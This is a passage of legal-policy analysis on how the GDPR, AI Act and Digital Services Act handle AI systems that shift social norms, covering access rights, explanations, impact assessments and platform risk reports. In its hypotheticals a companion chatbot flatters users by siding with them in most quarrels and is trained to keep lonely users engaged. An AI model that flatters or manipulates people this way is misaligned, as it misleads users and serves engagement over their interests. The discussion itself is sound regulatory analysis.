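The GDPR makes little provision for effects on people who did not consent. Nolan (2023), in *The Individual in EU Data Protection Law*, finds that the regulation is not entirely individualistic, but that the concept of the individual determines when it applies, how lawyers assess processing and who can seek redress. She also argues that treating people as separate individuals causes difficulty when data concern several people at once. For example, a companion chatbot's record of a couple's quarrel contains personal data about both partners, and one may want to keep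 it while the other wants it erased.

The AI Act mentions groups. For example, it bans certain systems that exploit a specific group's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The European Parliament's 2023 draft would have given groups a right to complain to an authority, but the final Act gives this right only to natural and legal persons.

In *Closing the EU Collective Redress Gap* (January 2026), Nikiforov distinguishes organised groups, groups that legislation treats as vulnerable, and groups that a system infers from anonymised data. He considers people in inferred groups the main victims who lack real access to compensation. He proposes giving "persons or groups of persons" an explicit right to representation under the AI Act and making it easier for organisations to represent people who have not signed up. These changes, which are not law, would align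 the Act with the GDPR and the EU's rules on representative legal action. A bolder reform would add groups to the GDPR's definition of a data subject, so that a group could demand access to data or object to their use.

A system that infers a group contains some rule for sorting people into it, but the people who share a norm may not match any category in the system. For example, a feed could make a town ruder without the platform having sorted anyone by town. Nikiforov's proposal would therefore help more with targeting and discrimination than with norms. Compensation is also an odd remedy here, since paying the residents would not make the town less rude.

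The Martens Centre (2025), the think tank of the European People's Party, proposes instead that organisations which process data should have a duty to act in the best interests of everyone potentially affected, including people who merely fit the same profile, much as lawyers must act for their clients. This extends the duty of loyalty that Solove proposed for users. But a platform would constantly have to serve people whose interests conflict, which a lawyer may not do in a dispute. For example, one user may want a feed full of furious arguments that makes the user's neighbours miserable.

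### Can a group consent?

Defenders of individual rights can fairly reply that such rights often protect a shared interest. Smuha mentions the *Urgenda* case, in which the Dutch Supreme Court in 2019 upheld an order that the state cut greenhouse gas emissions. The court relied on residents' rights to life and to private and family life, and everyone in the country stood to benefit. Freedom of expression can also serve other people, since one person who objects aloud may help end pluralistic ignorance.

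This reply works if the shared interest matches a right somebody already has. Smuha notes that courts usually still require proof of individual harm. A resident who complained that the feed had made the neighbours ruder would struggle to name the right it had violated, let alone show how much of the rudeness it had caused.

The group could also consent through a representative. Under a *data trust*, trustees manage many people's data or data rights and negotiate with companies on their behalf. This gives people more bargaining power, but Viljoen points out that private trusts usually represent only the people who supply data, not the people on whom companies use the results. A trust for Adam and other tattoo owners who uploaded pictures would leave out Ben. In the town, a trust would represent the feed's users, and the residents who had refused the feed would have no say.

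Workplaces offer a better model. In Germany, an elected works council must agree before an employer introduces technical systems for monitoring employees' conduct or performance. The council represents the whole workforce, including people who voted against it. A council or union could similarly negotiate over a messaging app that shows when someone has read a message, and so prevent a norm of instant replies. This works because it is clear who belongs to the workforce, the employer controls the app, and the same people will live with the norm.

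A citizens' assembly, made up of ordinary people chosen at random, could consider a feed that affects a whole country. Ireland's assembly made recommendations on abortion before voters decided the question in a 2018 referendum. Random selection makes an assembly resemble the public, but it does not authorize its members to consent for everyone else, so an assembly could more plausibly advise a parliament than replace it.

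Any such body may override a minority. Viljoen defends this in some cases, using the example of a public water authority in a drought-prone city. The authority wants data from every household to share out water fairly, and a resident named Cate objects. Leaving out Cate's home would hardly protect her, because the authority can learn about her from similar households. If many people opted out, the plan would fail, and the poorest districts would suffer most. Viljoen would accept compulsory collection if democratic institutions gave proper weight to all these interests, but she would keep some individual rights, such as a right not to be singled out from aggregate data.

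Her argument is more convincing for water than for norms. People need water whatever the majority thinks, but the majority and minority often disagree about whether a norm has become worse. Suppose the feed shows the town more same-sex couples holding hands, and most residents dislike seeing this become normal. Each of them could sincerely claim a cost of €0.01. If changes to the town's norms required its consent, the majority could veto the acceptance of same-sex couples.

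Pałka treats human rights as limits on political choice, which would rule out a vote on whether such couples may appear. Many other norms, such as how fast to answer a message, involve no obvious right. For those, a vote on how the feed selects posts is easier to defend than a vote on which norm should win, because it doesn't decide what anybody may think. The residents could decide, for instance, that ten people who post constantly should not take up half the feed.

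### Who shares the norm

Before a group can consent, someone must decide who belongs to it. Bicchieri calls the people whose behaviour and opinions matter to someone's choice a *reference network*. Suppose a feed shows parents many ten-year-olds with phones, and the parents at one school begin to think every ten-year-old should have one. Parents who don't use the feed clearly belong to the network, because their child may soon be the only one without a phone. It is less clear whether the network includes the children, the teachers, parents at the next school, or families who will arrive next year.

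The group cannot settle this by voting, since it would first have to decide who may vote. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Viljoen lists identifying the relevant "public" among the questions that democratic governance of data must answer. Identifying it is harder for norms because the reference network can change along with the norm. The parents may have looked only to their friends before the feed, but may compare themselves afterwards with strangers in another country who do not know they are part of that network.

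A single ranking rule on a platform also affects thousands of norms at once, each shared by a different network of people. Legislators could not give every network a veto, so they would have to rely on existing bodies. The EU could set rules for the ranking, a school could agree on a phone policy with parents, and a works council could negotiate over a workplace messaging app. These bodies would only roughly match the affected networks, because a body with enough power to regulate a global platform is much larger than most of the groups whose norms are changing.

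No such body exists for the couple with the chatbot. The network may consist of the two of them, and they could agree on a rule about the chatbot, but only if the partner knows about the chatbot and the user is willing. Otherwise, the law can protect the partner only by imposing duties on the provider that apply whether or not the user has consented.

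## Individual rights: access, objection, correction and explanation

The partner of a chatbot user has some rights under the GDPR without having agreed to anything. Chats about the couple contain the partner's data, so the partner may ask the provider for a copy of those passages. The partner must first know that the chatbot exists and which company runs it. The provider may refuse if it can show that it cannot identify the partner as the person the user calls "my boyfriend", unless the partner supplies enough detail to confirm this. The provider must also respect the rights of the user, who may have said those things in confidence.

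### The rights as a procedure

Articles 12 to 22 set out data subjects' rights. The controller must give some information unasked, such as why it uses the data and how long it will keep them. Most of the other rights begin with a request, which the controller must answer free of charge within one month. It may take two more months if requests are complex or numerous, provided it tells the person within the first month. If it has reasonable doubts about who is asking, it may demand further proof of identity. It may refuse a request that is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", for example because the same person keeps repeating it, but must be able to prove this. If it refuses, it must give its reasons within a month and explain how to complain.

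| Right | What the person can demand | When the controller may refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Access (Article 15) | A copy of their data, and information on purposes, recipients, storage period and source | To the extent that an answer would infringe other people's rights or expose trade secrets |
| Rectification (Article 16) | Correction of inaccurate data and completion of incomplete data | The data are accurate, and complete enough for their purpose |
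| Erasure (Article 17) | Deletion of data that the controller no longer needs or has no legal basis to keep | It needs the data for freedom of expression, a legal duty, legal claims or certain research |
| Portability (Article 20) | The data they provided, in a machine-readable form that another service can use | The processing rests on neither consent nor a contract |
| Objection (Article 21) | An end to processing that rests on legitimate interests or a public task | It has compelling grounds that outweigh the person's interests; it can never refuse for direct marketing |
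| Automated decisions (Article 22) | Freedom from solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | A contract requires the decision, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented |

Access supports most of the other rights, because people can hardly correct or contest a record they have never seen. They can also have the use of their data restricted under Article 18 while the controller checks a disputed fact or considers an objection.

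People cannot use the right to rectification to change an accurate record of what they once said. In the 2017 case about an examination script, the Court of Justice held that a candidate cannot use this right to correct wrong answers afterwards, because the script accurately records what the candidate knew that day. By the same reasoning, a chatbot user could not have an angry remark about a partner rectified just because the anger had passed, but could probably have it erased.

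Erasure can affect what other people see. In *Google Spain* (2014), decided under the Directive that preceded the GDPR, the Court held that a man could in principle require Google to stop listing newspaper notices about his old debts in searches for his name, though the newspaper could keep the pages online. This right to delisting is the closest data protection law comes to giving individuals a right over a ranking, and it covers only results about themselves.

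### What counts as a decision, and what the company must explain

In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice ruled that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by calculating a score and leaving another firm to make the final decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that an automated credit score is itself a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when making or ending a contract with the person.

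*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned what a person may learn about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. When she asked why, the credit agency said it had given certain data about her "equal weighting" and sent her a score that showed very good credit. An expert for the Vienna court thought she needed the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers.

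The Court of Justice held that she has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a formula alone nor a description of every step is enough. The agency must provide this explanation even if its system is complex. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

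Suppose a lender requires 60 points and an applicant scores 55: 25 for age, 20 for address and 10 for one year in the same job. The agency could tell the applicant that three years in the job would have earned 20 points instead of 10, enough to get the loan. If the applicant has in fact worked there for four years, they would then know to contest the length of employment on record.

If the company claims that an answer would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests. The Court rejected an Austrian law that generally excluded access in such cases.

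Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision is not solely automated. It covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring. If a decision based on such a system significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A job applicant could therefore ask about an AI ranking even if a recruiter made the final choice. The Act's rules on high-risk systems take effect in stages, so there is little evidence yet of how the right works in practice.

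### How the rights work in practice

Few people use most of these rights. Before the GDPR applied, about 40% of people in one survey said they would definitely use the right to erasure, but one and two years later only about 15% had done so. *The Gap Between Data Rights Ideals and Reality* (Potter, Corren and colleagues, 2023) takes these figures from a review of 201 studies, news articles and other sources. In another survey, only 7% had used the right to portability, and some companies had not received a single access request in a year. By contrast, about two-thirds of American consumers had opted out of retailers' marketing emails, which usually takes a click or two and has an obvious result.

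Those who do make requests get uneven answers. In earlier studies that *Let My Data Go* (2026) summarises, between 55% and 93% of popular websites and businesses responded. When researchers asked all registered data brokers for the data the brokers held on them, more than 40% did not respond. *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (Pöhn and Gruschka, 2025) examined the answers of major online services and found none that met every requirement.

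Companies have difficulty verifying who is requesting personal data. Potter and colleagues describe experiments in which impostors using a lookalike email address obtained another person's data in roughly 30% to 70% of attempts. Stricter checks would prevent this but would also block some genuine requests. Companies refused every request from researchers who offered only an IP address as proof of identity, although a company may have little else that identifies a visitor.

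Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test of how social media platforms answer access requests, in *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer*. They had automated accounts browse TikTok, Instagram and YouTube for a month, recorded what the accounts did, and compared this with the files the platforms supplied on request. TikTok's files matched the record, while Instagram's and YouTube's had gaps. No platform stated in its files why it collected each kind of data, how long it kept the data or who else received it. YouTube supplied everything the user had watched since joining, TikTok about six months of viewing history, and Instagram two weeks at most.

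Two weeks is too short for someone to tell whether a feed has changed their idea of what is normal. The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues lasted about seven weeks, and norms may take longer to change than opinions.

Karnam and colleagues also surveyed 400 people in Germany, France, Italy and Spain about what makes such a file easy to understand. Respondents took "concise" to mean that the file contains only the relevant information and "transparent" to mean that it contains everything. The GDPR requires both, so the researchers propose a display that lets users choose the level of detail.

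### Access requests used together

Many people's files together can show much more about how a system treats people in general than one person's file can. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, supported by a union, used access requests this way to find out how software assigned their work. The companies objected that the drivers wanted the data for other disputes. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court held that this was not an abuse of the right, although it rejected many of the drivers' demands. The drivers won much more on appeal in 2023. The judges held that Uber had made automated decisions when it closed several drivers' accounts over suspected fraud, because human involvement was little more than symbolic. They also ordered the companies to explain how their systems allocated rides and set prices.

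Researchers do something similar through *data donation*, in which volunteers request their own files and pass them on. Karnam and colleagues list studies that used such files to examine health, news consumption, political content and recommendation algorithms. *Does Ad-Free Mean Less Data Collection?* (2026) used access requests to compare what platforms collect from people who pay and people who see ads. The method depends on accurate and complete files, but 86% of surveyed researchers who had used it doubted the files' reliability. Volunteers may also differ from other users, for instance by being more worried about privacy.

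The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal could make these uses harder. It would let controllers refuse or charge for access requests if people abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A company would probably argue that wage bargaining is such a purpose. Losing these uses would be a considerable loss for oversight of norm-shaping systems, because effects on a group are visible only when somebody combines individuals' files.

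### From access to comparison

For an engagement-ranked feed, the right of access could be extended to let users see how their own feed differs from other people's. The platform might report that 30% of the posts a user saw last month were hostile, compared with 20% for the average user. It would not have to reveal anyone else's data.

But comparing feeds does not reveal a distortion that they all share. On the imaginary platform with ten hostile users, each reader of an unranked feed would learn that their feed was typical and might conclude that most people are hostile. They would learn more from a comparison with the population, which would show that 53% of the posts they saw were hostile but only 10% of users wrote such posts. Similarly, if a writing assistant gave everyone's suggestions the same slant, users who compared their suggestions would find no difference.

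A companion chatbot's user can already request the chats, but may not want to read eight months of them. A count of how often the chatbot took the user's side would be more useful. If the provider reported that it had done so in 46 of 50 quarrels, the user would have some reason to discount its opinion of the next one. The provider would need a reliable way to classify the replies, and the count alone could not show flattery, because some users are in the right most of the time.

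### Explaining a post, a sentence and a reply

Article 22 and the explanation it provides for rarely cover influence on norms. A platform decides automatically where to place each post, but a single placement hardly affects anyone as significantly as the refusal of a loan. The effect comes from thousands of placements together, and Article 22 provides no obvious way to assess them together. Article 86 of the AI Act has a similar limit. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems meant to influence how people vote, which might cover a writing assistant built for a campaign. A person using the assistant to write would still have no right to an explanation, because nobody has made a decision about that person.

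On a bold reading, the SCHUFA judgment could help the chatbot user's partner. If the user decides to end the relationship, drawing strongly on the chatbot's assessment that the partner is at fault, then an automated assessment has significantly affected the partner. A court probably wouldn't go that far, because SCHUFA concerned a company's scores and other companies' contracts, and few judges would want to review how people choose their partners.

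If a legislator extended the right anyway, the Court's idea of explaining how different data would have changed the result would work better for some of the three systems than for others. It would work fairly well for the feed, where a user could be told, "If you had not watched three angry videos to the end on Tuesday, this post would have been fortieth instead of first." The user would learn which behaviour had affected the ranking and could change that behaviour.

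For the slanted writing assistant, a truthful explanation would be that no change in the writer's data would have made any difference. This kind of explanation covers only causes specific to the individual, so it cannot reveal a cause that affects all users alike. The writer would instead need to know what the assistant suggests to people who start by arguing the opposite side.

The chatbot's user could learn most if the provider also ran the quarrel through the chatbot as the partner would tell it, and showed the user both replies. If each reply favored whoever was telling the story, the user would see that the chatbot's support had little to do with who was right. Users can already try this themselves, but someone who went to a chatbot for comfort may not feel like arguing the other side.

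An explanation can also be false. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) reports that TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. A chatbot asked "Why did you say that?" generates another plausible text, which may not describe how it produced the first. A right to an explanation is therefore of little use unless somebody can check the answer, as the court or authority can when a company invokes trade secrets.

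### A feed without profiling

The Digital Services Act (DSA) already applies two versions of these rights to social media. Article 27 requires online platforms to state in their terms the main criteria they use to rank content, and why some criteria count for more than others. If a platform offers several rankings, users must be able to switch between them easily and at any time. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that is not based on profiling. This resembles the right to object, except that users need no grounds and the platform cannot refuse.

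Independent auditors must check compliance every year. Solarova and colleagues read the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which appeared in late 2024. On Facebook and Instagram, the auditors confirmed that a switch existed and was easy to reach. TikTok's auditors admitted that they could not establish whether choosing an option had properly changed the recommendations throughout the period. TikTok received a negative conclusion because of this admission, while other platforms passed although their auditors had faced comparable difficulties.

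A Dutch court was stricter with Facebook and Instagram. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in September 2025 because both apps returned to the profiled feed whenever users reopened them or moved to another section. Fabbri (2026) recounts in *Ineffective by design* that the Amsterdam District Court found a breach of Articles 27 and 38 within weeks. The court reasoned that moving to another section is not a choice to be profiled again, and that having to repeat the choice wears people down. It ordered Meta to remember the choice and make the option easy to find, or face a penalty of €100,000 a day.

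Meta told the court that the changes would take six to twelve months. It introduced them for most Dutch users on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling. In March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) upheld the order and raised the maximum penalty from €5 million to €10 million. By then Meta had stopped contesting the breach in that appeal, though it still disputes the breach and plans to contest it in separate proceedings. In May it took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. Bits of Freedom had also complained that the feed without profiling lacked some essential functions. The judges did not rule on this because the group had made no claim based on it, so users who refuse profiling may still lose some of those functions.

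Little is known about how many people use the option. In August 2025 the Commission invited bids for research into, among other things, how often users switch to a feed without profiling. *Contesting personalized recommender systems* surveyed 6,217 people in six countries, and about 20% said they would opt out of personalised recommendations. If they followed through only as often as people who had planned to use the right to erasure, 7% or 8% of respondents would opt out.

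Evidence on similar settings also suggests modest use. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found that 22% of users did not know that platforms offer controls over what they see, and another 47% knew but had never used them. In Germany, WIK's *Consumer experiences with DSA-related settings and handling problematic content* reports that people often give up partway through the settings if they expect far-reaching consequences. Meta correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional reminder to take a break, according to KGI's *Measuring Risk* (2026), which draws on documents from American lawsuits.

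The effect on those who do switch may also be small. In the experiment on X, turning the algorithm off did not measurably change the views of people who had been using it. Researchers with access to Meta's data could study the effects of the Dutch order by comparing Dutch and Belgian users before and after January 2026. The comparison would show how many more people keep the feed without profiling when the app remembers their choice, and whether their beliefs about other people change.

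Objecting to particular content is harder than changing the whole feed. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) tested TikTok with researcher-controlled accounts and found that marking a video "Not Interested" was the most effective explicit way to stop unwanted content, but TikTok has put this option where users are unlikely to look for it.

Article 38 does not help users of a typical writing assistant or companion chatbot, because it applies only to very large platforms and search engines, and because these tools do not influence users mainly through profiling. A closer counterpart would be a right to object to the system's goal. Users could then choose a feed ranked by what they say they value, or a chatbot that its developer has not trained to win high ratings. *Agentic AI* (2026) notes that companies have partly adopted rankings that combine engagement with users' stated values and other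 aims, but that experts still disagree about how much difference this makes. Users would also have to trust the company's description of the goal, since they can see only the results.

### Correcting a norm

Rectification and erasure have no clear counterpart for norms, because no controller holds people's expectations as a record that it could change.

The closest equivalent of an inaccurate record is a false belief about what other people do or approve of. Article 19 of the GDPR could serve as a starting point for correcting such beliefs. It requires a controller that corrects or erases data to tell everyone who received the data from it, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A platform that had misled users about their neighbours could similarly send a correction to everyone who saw the false information. The autocomplete experiments give some reason to doubt that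 this would work, because telling people afterwards that the assistant was biased did not undo the shift in their opinions. But those experiments measured opinions on an issue. The belief that most users are hostile is about a fact, and may be easier to correct by giving people the actual figure.

The correction must also come early enough. If people wrongly believe that insults are normal and begin to insult one another, the belief becomes true. Accurate figures from the platform would then only confirm the new norm.

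The right to erasure is similarly hard to apply to a trained model. Potter and colleagues describe guidance from the British data protection authority under which a company that receives an erasure request has to delete the model only if it contains the person's data or allows someone to infer them. A writer can therefore have an old essay removed from a company's files without any change to the model. Retraining the model without the essay would be expensive and, like an objection to the essay's use in training, would hardly affect the model's slant.

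Even if a provider could reverse a change in a norm, an individual right to demand it would be hard to justify. Correcting one person's address hardly affects anyone else, but a resident who used such a right to reverse a town's new norm would be deciding for everyone who lives there, including those who prefer the new norm. A neighbour could then use the same right to demand the opposite.

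## Duties on the organisation: principles, design and impact assessment

A duty on the provider avoids this conflict between neighbours because it applies whether or not anyone makes a demand. Much of the GDPR consists of such duties, which benefit people without requiring them to read, click or request anything.

### Accountability and design

The accountability principle in Article 5(2) puts the burden of proof on the controller. If an authority asks a companion chatbot's provider why it keeps chats for three years, the provider must justify that period. Article 24 requires the controller to take measures that suit the risks of its processing and to update them when necessary. Under other articles, the controller must generally keep records of its processing and report a data breach within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. In some cases it must also appoint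 a data protection officer, an adviser whom it may not instruct on how to do the job.

Article 25 requires organisations to build the principles into a system from the planning stage, which is called *data protection by design*. It also requires *data protection by default*, so until the user changes a setting, the system may process only the data that each purpose needs. For instance, if the chatbot works without saving voice recordings, saving them must be switched off at the start.

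*Regulation by design* (Prifti, Morley and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 174 articles on regulating through design and found three main methods. *Hardcoding* builds in a fixed rule, such as automatic encryption. *Softcoding* gives users information and choices. *Assessment criteria* help a company judge the risks of a design. Hardcoding protects people who pay no attention, but it handles context badly. For example, a chatbot that automatically deleted everything about third parties would protect the data of a user's partner, but it couldn't help a user who wanted advice about a quarrel with that partner.

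Prifti and colleagues also note that Article 25 places its duty on organisations, not designers. A firm that only supplies the chatbot's language model may therefore have no duty under it, even if the firm's training choices largely determine how much the chatbot flatters people. The chatbot's provider does have the duty, but could probably meet it with a product that stores very little personal data and still flatters everyone.

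### The impact assessment, from trigger to regulator

Articles 35 and 36 require a *data protection impact assessment* for the riskiest processing. For the companion chatbot, it would go roughly like this:

1. The provider checks whether its processing is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Article 35 names three cases in which an assessment is mandatory, including large-scale processing of sensitive data. A popular companion chatbot falls under this one, because users talk about their health and sex lives.
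2. The provider describes what it will do with the data and why.
3. It examines whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. It might find, for example, that the chatbot needs to remember last month's quarrel but not the partner's full name.
4. It assesses the risks to data subjects, such as a leak of the chats.
5. It chooses measures against those risks, taking the data protection officer's advice and, where appropriate, asking data subjects for their views.
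6. If a high risk would remain, it must consult the authority before it starts. The authority has eight weeks to give written advice, can take another six in complex cases, and can forbid the processing.

The provider must finish all this before processing begins, and must review the assessment if the risk changes. This means that while the design is still easy to change, the provider has to consider the people its product may harm.

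The wording of Article 35 leaves some room for harms other than leaks. Its trigger refers to the rights and freedoms of "natural persons", which includes people whose data the provider does not hold. The provider need only assess the risks to data subjects, but its measures against those risks must also take account of "other persons concerned". The rights at stake include freedom of thought and expression. But a provider could hardly record "users may stop expecting to apologise" as a risk to a right, because nobody has a right to that expectation.

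The procedure is also weak because the provider doesn't have to publish the assessment and rates its own remaining risk. If it rates that risk "medium", it doesn't have to consult the authority. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would introduce a common template and a single EU list of processing that requires an assessment, replacing the national lists. This would make assessments easier to compare, but the provider would still rate its own risk.

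### Principles for all software

Purtova and Huyskes (2024), in *General Principles of Code*, would keep the GDPR's principles and apply them to the design and use of all software that affects people, whether or not it processes personal data. They think software deserves its own law because it amplifies existing problems. It operates at scale, so a government that wanted to stop paying a benefit to working mothers could do so within seconds by selecting records on sex, number of children and employment. Its outcomes also persist, because people tend to trust a computer's answer and seldom question it.

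A single slanted writing assistant can make the same suggestion to millions of people. Norms can also persist because people who privately doubt them assume that others approve.

The table gives Purtova and Huyskes's version of each principle. The last column applies it to an assistant that favours standardised testing in schools.

| GDPR principle | Version for software | Possible duty for the assistant's provider |
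|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness, fairness and transparency | Design and use obey existing law, treat people fairly in process and outcome, and are open to view | Disclose the slant, and perhaps remove it as unfair |
| Purpose limitation | Software serves specific, legitimate purposes, and nobody moves it to an incompatible one | Do not offer a tool built for campaign leaflets to pupils writing essays |
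| Data minimisation and storage limitation | Automation and each feature must be necessary and proportionate | Show why a tool for correcting grammar needs to suggest arguments |
| Accuracy | Software performs as intended and rests on sound science, not marketing claims | Test the suggestions before advertising them as neutral |
| Integrity and confidentiality | Design and use take account of cybersecurity | Stop outsiders from tampering with the suggestions |
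| Accountability | Those responsible document and justify their choices | Record how they chose the training text and what their tests found |

These duties would apply even to an assistant that ran on the writer's laptop and sent nothing back, a case the GDPR may not cover because it applies only to personal data. Proportionality is probably the most useful of them for norms, because it lets an authority question a feature without first deciding which opinion on school testing is right. Accuracy helps less, because an assistant that its maker slanted on purpose performs as intended.

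Purpose limitation is difficult to apply to a general-purpose model, which people may use both for help with a tax letter and for company. Purtova and Huyskes acknowledge this problem. They also leave open how to divide responsibility when several companies supply parts of a product, though they lean towards applying the principles broadly.

One objection is that "fair" and "proportionate" are too vague to obey. The philosopher Joseph Raz thought that law should regulate behaviour by rules as far as possible, because rules are more certain than principles. Purtova and Huyskes reply with the work of John Braithwaite, who argued that this holds for simple and stable matters such as traffic. In fields that are complex, change quickly and involve a lot of money, he argued, companies with good lawyers use detailed rules to find out what the law leaves uncovered. Braithwaite compared nursing home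 inspections in Australia and the United States, and found that inspectors judged more consistently in Australia, where the law set broad principles about residents' quality of life, than in the United States, where it set very detailed rules.

Purtova and Huyskes see the same pattern in Meta's search for a legal basis for personalised advertising, which moved from consent to contract and eventually back to consent as authorities rejected one basis after another. They think a simple principle against targeting people with commercial content based on their behaviour or traits would have been more certain. That is probably true, but this principle is a fairly precise ban, so it does little to show that a principle such as "be fair" would have worked.

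The comparison with nursing homes is also optimistic. Inspectors can talk to residents and see whether they are clean, fed and occupied, and most people broadly agree on what good care is. There is no similar agreement about good influence on norms. Purtova and Huyskes concede that nobody has tested Braithwaite's result on digital technology. They propose that regulators and companies develop a shared understanding through continuing discussion, and that programmers study legal ideas of fairness while lawyers study software. This might make decisions more consistent, but users and their neighbours would need to take part in the discussion too.

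### Infrastructure and loyalty

Yang and Yan distinguish data protection from privacy and regard data as infrastructure, meaning a resource that many people can use at once and that supports many other activities. They conclude from this that the organisations that run the infrastructure should bear most of the responsibility for its effects. Individuals would keep consent and their other rights, but the system would no longer depend on their using them.

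Many of the tools already exist in Articles 5(2), 25 and 35, and Yang and Yan want authorities to use them more forcefully. They want impact assessments to cover harm to groups and society. Authorities would test systems from the outside without waiting for a complaint, demand information about training data and model weights, and order a company to reorganise a system that keeps breaking the law. Yang and Yan also support Cohen and colleagues' proposal for a public research institute to handle requests for data about such systems.

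They admit that the GDPR already burdens small firms disproportionately and that some authorities lack staff, and they respond that infrastructure needs sustained investment. This is a reasonable answer to the staff shortage but a less convincing one for small firms, whose burden would grow if assessments also had to cover effects on society.

A norm resembles infrastructure in some ways. Everyone in a town can rely on a norm of civil argument at once, and it supports public meetings, businesses and friendships. But the law sets no limit on rudeness that an inspector could test for, as it does for lead in a town's water.

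*Reforming the EU's GDPR and AI Act* (Czarnocki, 2025) develops the Martens Centre's proposal for a *duty of loyalty*, a duty to act in the best interests of everyone affected. The idea comes from the American scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog. Czarnocki would make this duty central to the GDPR and stricter for organisations with more *data power*, the ability to profile people and influence their opinions through control of data, AI systems and platforms. A local bakery with a mailing list would have very light duties, while a large social network would have strict ones.

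Czarnocki objects that the GDPR rewards procedure. Companies sign long chains of contracts, and those at the end apply the rules without knowing why anyone collected the data. Under a duty of loyalty, a company would instead have to show evidence that it was acting in people's interests, or at least not against them.

The duty of loyalty suits a companion chatbot well, because the user confides in it. A provider that trained the chatbot to make lonely users stay longer would find it hard to argue that this was loyal. Scaling the duty to data power causes a problem, however, because a start-up with 2,000 devoted users may have a great deal of power over each of them despite having little over society.

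In exchange, Czarnocki would repeal the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models, and keep its bans and transparency rules. He argues that AI development always involves personal data, so the reformed GDPR would cover the same risks. It could even cover the assistant on the laptop, through the data its maker used in training. But the duty would depend on what was in the training text, which has little to do with how strongly the assistant influences a writer. Czarnocki accepts that the law may have to cover more than personal data.

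Loyalty and fairness give regulators wide discretion. One authority might think a loyal chatbot should comfort its users, and another that it should tell them when they are wrong. A provider could not know in advance which view would prevail. An authority under political pressure could also call a feed disloyal for showing opinions that the government disliked. Companies can appeal to the courts, but the judges would have to interpret the same broad terms.

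### Systemic-risk reports under the Digital Services Act

The DSA already requires something close to an impact assessment for norms. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Commission added ChatGPT to this group in August 2026, as a search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Newly listed services have four months to carry out their first assessment, so ChatGPT's is due around December 2026. Many people use ChatGPT for writing or companionship, but it is unclear how far a search engine's duties extend to those uses.

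Under Article 34, these companies must assess the *systemic risks* of their services every year and before they introduce features likely to have a critical impact. The DSA lists such risks without defining the term, as *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out. The list includes illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, civic discourse, elections, public health, children and mental well-being. It does not include changes in norms, but a feed that made insults seem normal could well harm civic discourse. Companies must consider how their ranking contributes to each risk, and this duty applies whether or not personal data is involved.

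Article 35 then requires the company to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks. Article 37 requires a yearly independent audit, which the company pays for. If the auditor finds failings, the company must report what it has done about them or justify doing something else. The public can read the risk assessments and audits, though companies may remove confidential passages.

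Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data to study systemic risks. The Commission's detailed rules took effect in October 2025, and their examples of such data include the results of a platform's own experiments with new features. These results could be very useful for research on norms, because a platform can randomly assign users to different rankings and outsiders usually can't. But researchers can only request data that exist, which won't include users' answers about what they think of one another unless the platform has asked them.

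The published reports have disappointed most people who have studied them. According to *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), regulators had given no guidance on method, and almost every platform in the first published round used a different one. *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026), by ECNL, a centre for non-profit law in The Hague, examined three rounds of reports from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Each report runs to more than 100 pages, but none explains what level of risk the company considers acceptable. TikTok rated its remaining risk to fundamental rights as "medium" without showing how it reached that rating. ECNL asks whether the reports are mere "check box" exercises.

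One of its examples shows how a precise figure can mislead. X reported that people appealed against about 2% of the labels that restrict a post's reach, and that it overturned 1% of the labels they appealed. X took this to mean that its labelling was roughly 99% accurate. Out of 10,000 labelled posts, that would be 200 appeals and two reversals. The 99% figure measures only how often X upheld its own labels on appeal, so it doesn't cover the 9,800 posts whose labels nobody appealed.

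In *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), the civil society groups Liberties and EPD examined how the reports platforms published in November 2025 cover elections and public debate. They found no baselines, no comparison with alternative measures, and no indicators of outcomes such as polarisation. The platforms mostly blamed bad actors and treated their own ranking as neutral. This omits the main problem with the ranked feed, which is that it can distort people's picture of one another even if every user is genuine. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, published a first overview of the risks but set no benchmarks.

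The newest reports cover more of the relevant risks. Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that Google has added unhealthy relationships with chatbots to the risks it lists. Auditors can also be firm. Pornhub's auditor rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, after it again refused to check all visitors' ages.

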